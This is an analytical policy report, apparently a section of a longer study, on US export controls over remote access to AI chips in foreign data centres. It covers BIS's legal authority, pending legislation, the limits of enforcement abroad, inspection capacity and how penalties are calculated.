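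### Whether BIS has authority over remote use

In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not an export, and it confirmed that position in 2014. It now says that remote use has been covered since its October 2023 chip rule if a Chinese company is the main user of the data centre. BIS bases this on the rule's wording, which covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China.

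Lawyers have objected to the new interpretation. National Law Review argues that the 2023 text never expressly included computing delivered as a service, and calls the interpretation retroactive. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. This argument is good but not conclusive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has.

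BIS can reply that its new rule requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre whose intended use it restricts, whereas the 2009 advice concerned a provider that shipped nothing to its customer. Export law has long allowed controls based on how a product will be used. Alvarez & Marsal also point out that BIS had already warned companies that providing access to chips for AI training might require a licence if they had reason to know that it would benefit users from arms-embargoed countries.

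BIS's legal position therefore seems fairly strong for new shipments. It is weaker for chips already installed, because BIS treats a change of customer as a transfer even though the chip stays where it is. That comes close to licensing the service itself. BIS's position is weakest for rentals before November 2026. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could plausibly say that it did not know it was breaking the law, which would make a criminal conviction difficult. A civil penalty might not require proof of such knowledge, but the operator could still argue that BIS had not given fair notice.

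The limitation period is five years, so BIS's claims over the earliest deals under the 2023 rule would begin to expire in November 2028. BIS wants Congress to extend the period to ten years.

A court may not settle the dispute soon. The export control statute exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its legal authority, or raise the issue in defence against a penalty. But a company that depends on BIS for licences has good reason not to bring a test case.

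### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled equipment. According to Kasanmascheff, the Department could require a licence for remote access if it determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

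The Department would then no longer need to connect each rental to an export or transfer of the chips. It could probably also regulate foreign customers of data centres in Virginia, whom the Remote Access Rule leaves out. The Act would not settle what BIS's 2023 rule meant, so the dispute over earlier rentals would remain.

The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Congress may reach much the same result through the AI Overwatch Act, to which the White House added provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times. Eastland reported that this act is one of the three bills due to go into the annual defence legislation. The final wording was not public by 4 December, so it was unclear whether it would confirm BIS's present rule or give BIS wider powers.

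### Foreign-made chips and foreign governments

BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they go. The Megaspeed listing started an argument about how far that authority extends. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because BIS had not added a "Footnote 4" designation. That designation extends a listing to many foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan.

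Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, and that the listing makes BIS likely to refuse a licence for them. The omission therefore matters mainly for slower chips outside entry 3A090, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy from Taiwan without a licence.

BIS needs the help of other governments to use these powers abroad, and few have equivalent laws. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* compares the allies' laws. Most allies can add products to their control lists. In 2023, the Netherlands restricted chipmaking machines under a public-security provision of EU law, and Japan did so under a 1949 trade law. But the allies generally have no close equivalent to the US rule on foreign-made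 products, and their controls on particular buyers and uses are narrower. The EU and its members have no general list like the Entity List, so they must use sanctions to restrict a named company.

A German operator that rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese retailer without a US licence may have broken American law, but German officials might have no German law to enforce. They might also prefer not to act, since China has threatened countries that join US controls. The international control lists offer little help because changes require unanimous agreement and can take up to three years. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the main list of dual-use goods, so it can block additions.

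Malaysia had 55 operating data centres in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects, and wants to keep the investment. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the trade minister said he saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought chips for its own data centres. After the US listing, the Malaysian government said it would advise operators not to host or serve the listed companies. Operators will probably follow the advice because they need American chips, but it gives Malaysian officials no new power to inspect their records.

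In a separate case in 2025, Singapore used its ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Because the alleged victim is the supplier, a host country can bring such a case without adopting US export rules, as long as the supplier did not know who the real users were. Singapore is also continuing its own investigation of Megaspeed.

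The United States can put pressure on host governments. BIS says it is considering import restrictions and less favourable export treatment for countries that help companies evade the new rule. Such threats may persuade a country that needs chips, but they also give it a reason to find another supplier.

### Buyers with another supplier

Opponents of stricter controls often compare chips with satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers began selling satellites with no American parts. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, warns that the chip bills would have the same effect. It says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

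The article gives no source for those numbers. They also describe sales in China, where Beijing is encouraging companies to use domestic chips, so they are weak evidence that a data centre in Johor or Frankfurt would switch. The operator would have to move its customers' software to a different system, and Huawei may not have many chips to spare for export. The argument will become stronger if Huawei can offer foreign operators large quantities at good prices. A data centre with only Huawei chips would also not be included in the Remote Access Rule's capacity count, and BIS could no longer threaten to cut off its next shipment from Nvidia.

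### Officers and fines

Congress raised BIS's budget from about $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for 2026. The 2026 budget is less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The bureau has fewer than 600 employees, who handle export controls on many goods besides chips, from machine tools to aircraft parts. About a dozen export control officers work abroad. Fist and Grunewald reported in 2023 that only one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

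If that officer spent three days on each of Malaysia's 55 data centres, including travel and paperwork, visiting them all once would take 165 working days. That would leave about three months of the working year for Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the rest of the region. American agents can also fly in for particular cases, and some data centres have no advanced chips.

BIS's worldwide capacity is also limited. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, covering all kinds of goods. The world's frontier AI chips could form at most about 26,600 clusters at the Remote Access Rule's threshold. The actual number is certainly much lower, but visiting even a tenth of that maximum once would take the whole programme nearly two years. BIS will have to choose sites from sales records, tips and reports, so the quality of those reports matters more than the number of inspectors.

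The agency relies on large penalties to compensate for infrequent checks. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a Chinese company through South Korea. Cadence, a chip-design software company, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million. Neither settlement involved AI chips. The government says its export penalties have increased eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but the joint statement does not give the totals or periods behind that figure.

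The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a smuggler resells chips for 30% more than they cost, a fine of twice the purchase price would cancel the expected profit once the chance of paying it reached 15%. Individuals also face up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the export control law. These penalties are a threat only if the authorities can catch someone who has money or can be arrested.

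For a data-centre operator, the maximum penalty depends on what counts as the transaction. An operator that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each earns about $35 million a year. If BIS used the value of the chips, at $25,000 each, the maximum would be $100 million, twice their value. But the operator owns the chips and does not sell them to the customer. If a court decided that the transfer had no sale value and treated it as one violation, the maximum would be about $374,000, roughly four days' rent. BIS could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in the final rule how it will value a change of use and whether each day of access is a separate violation.
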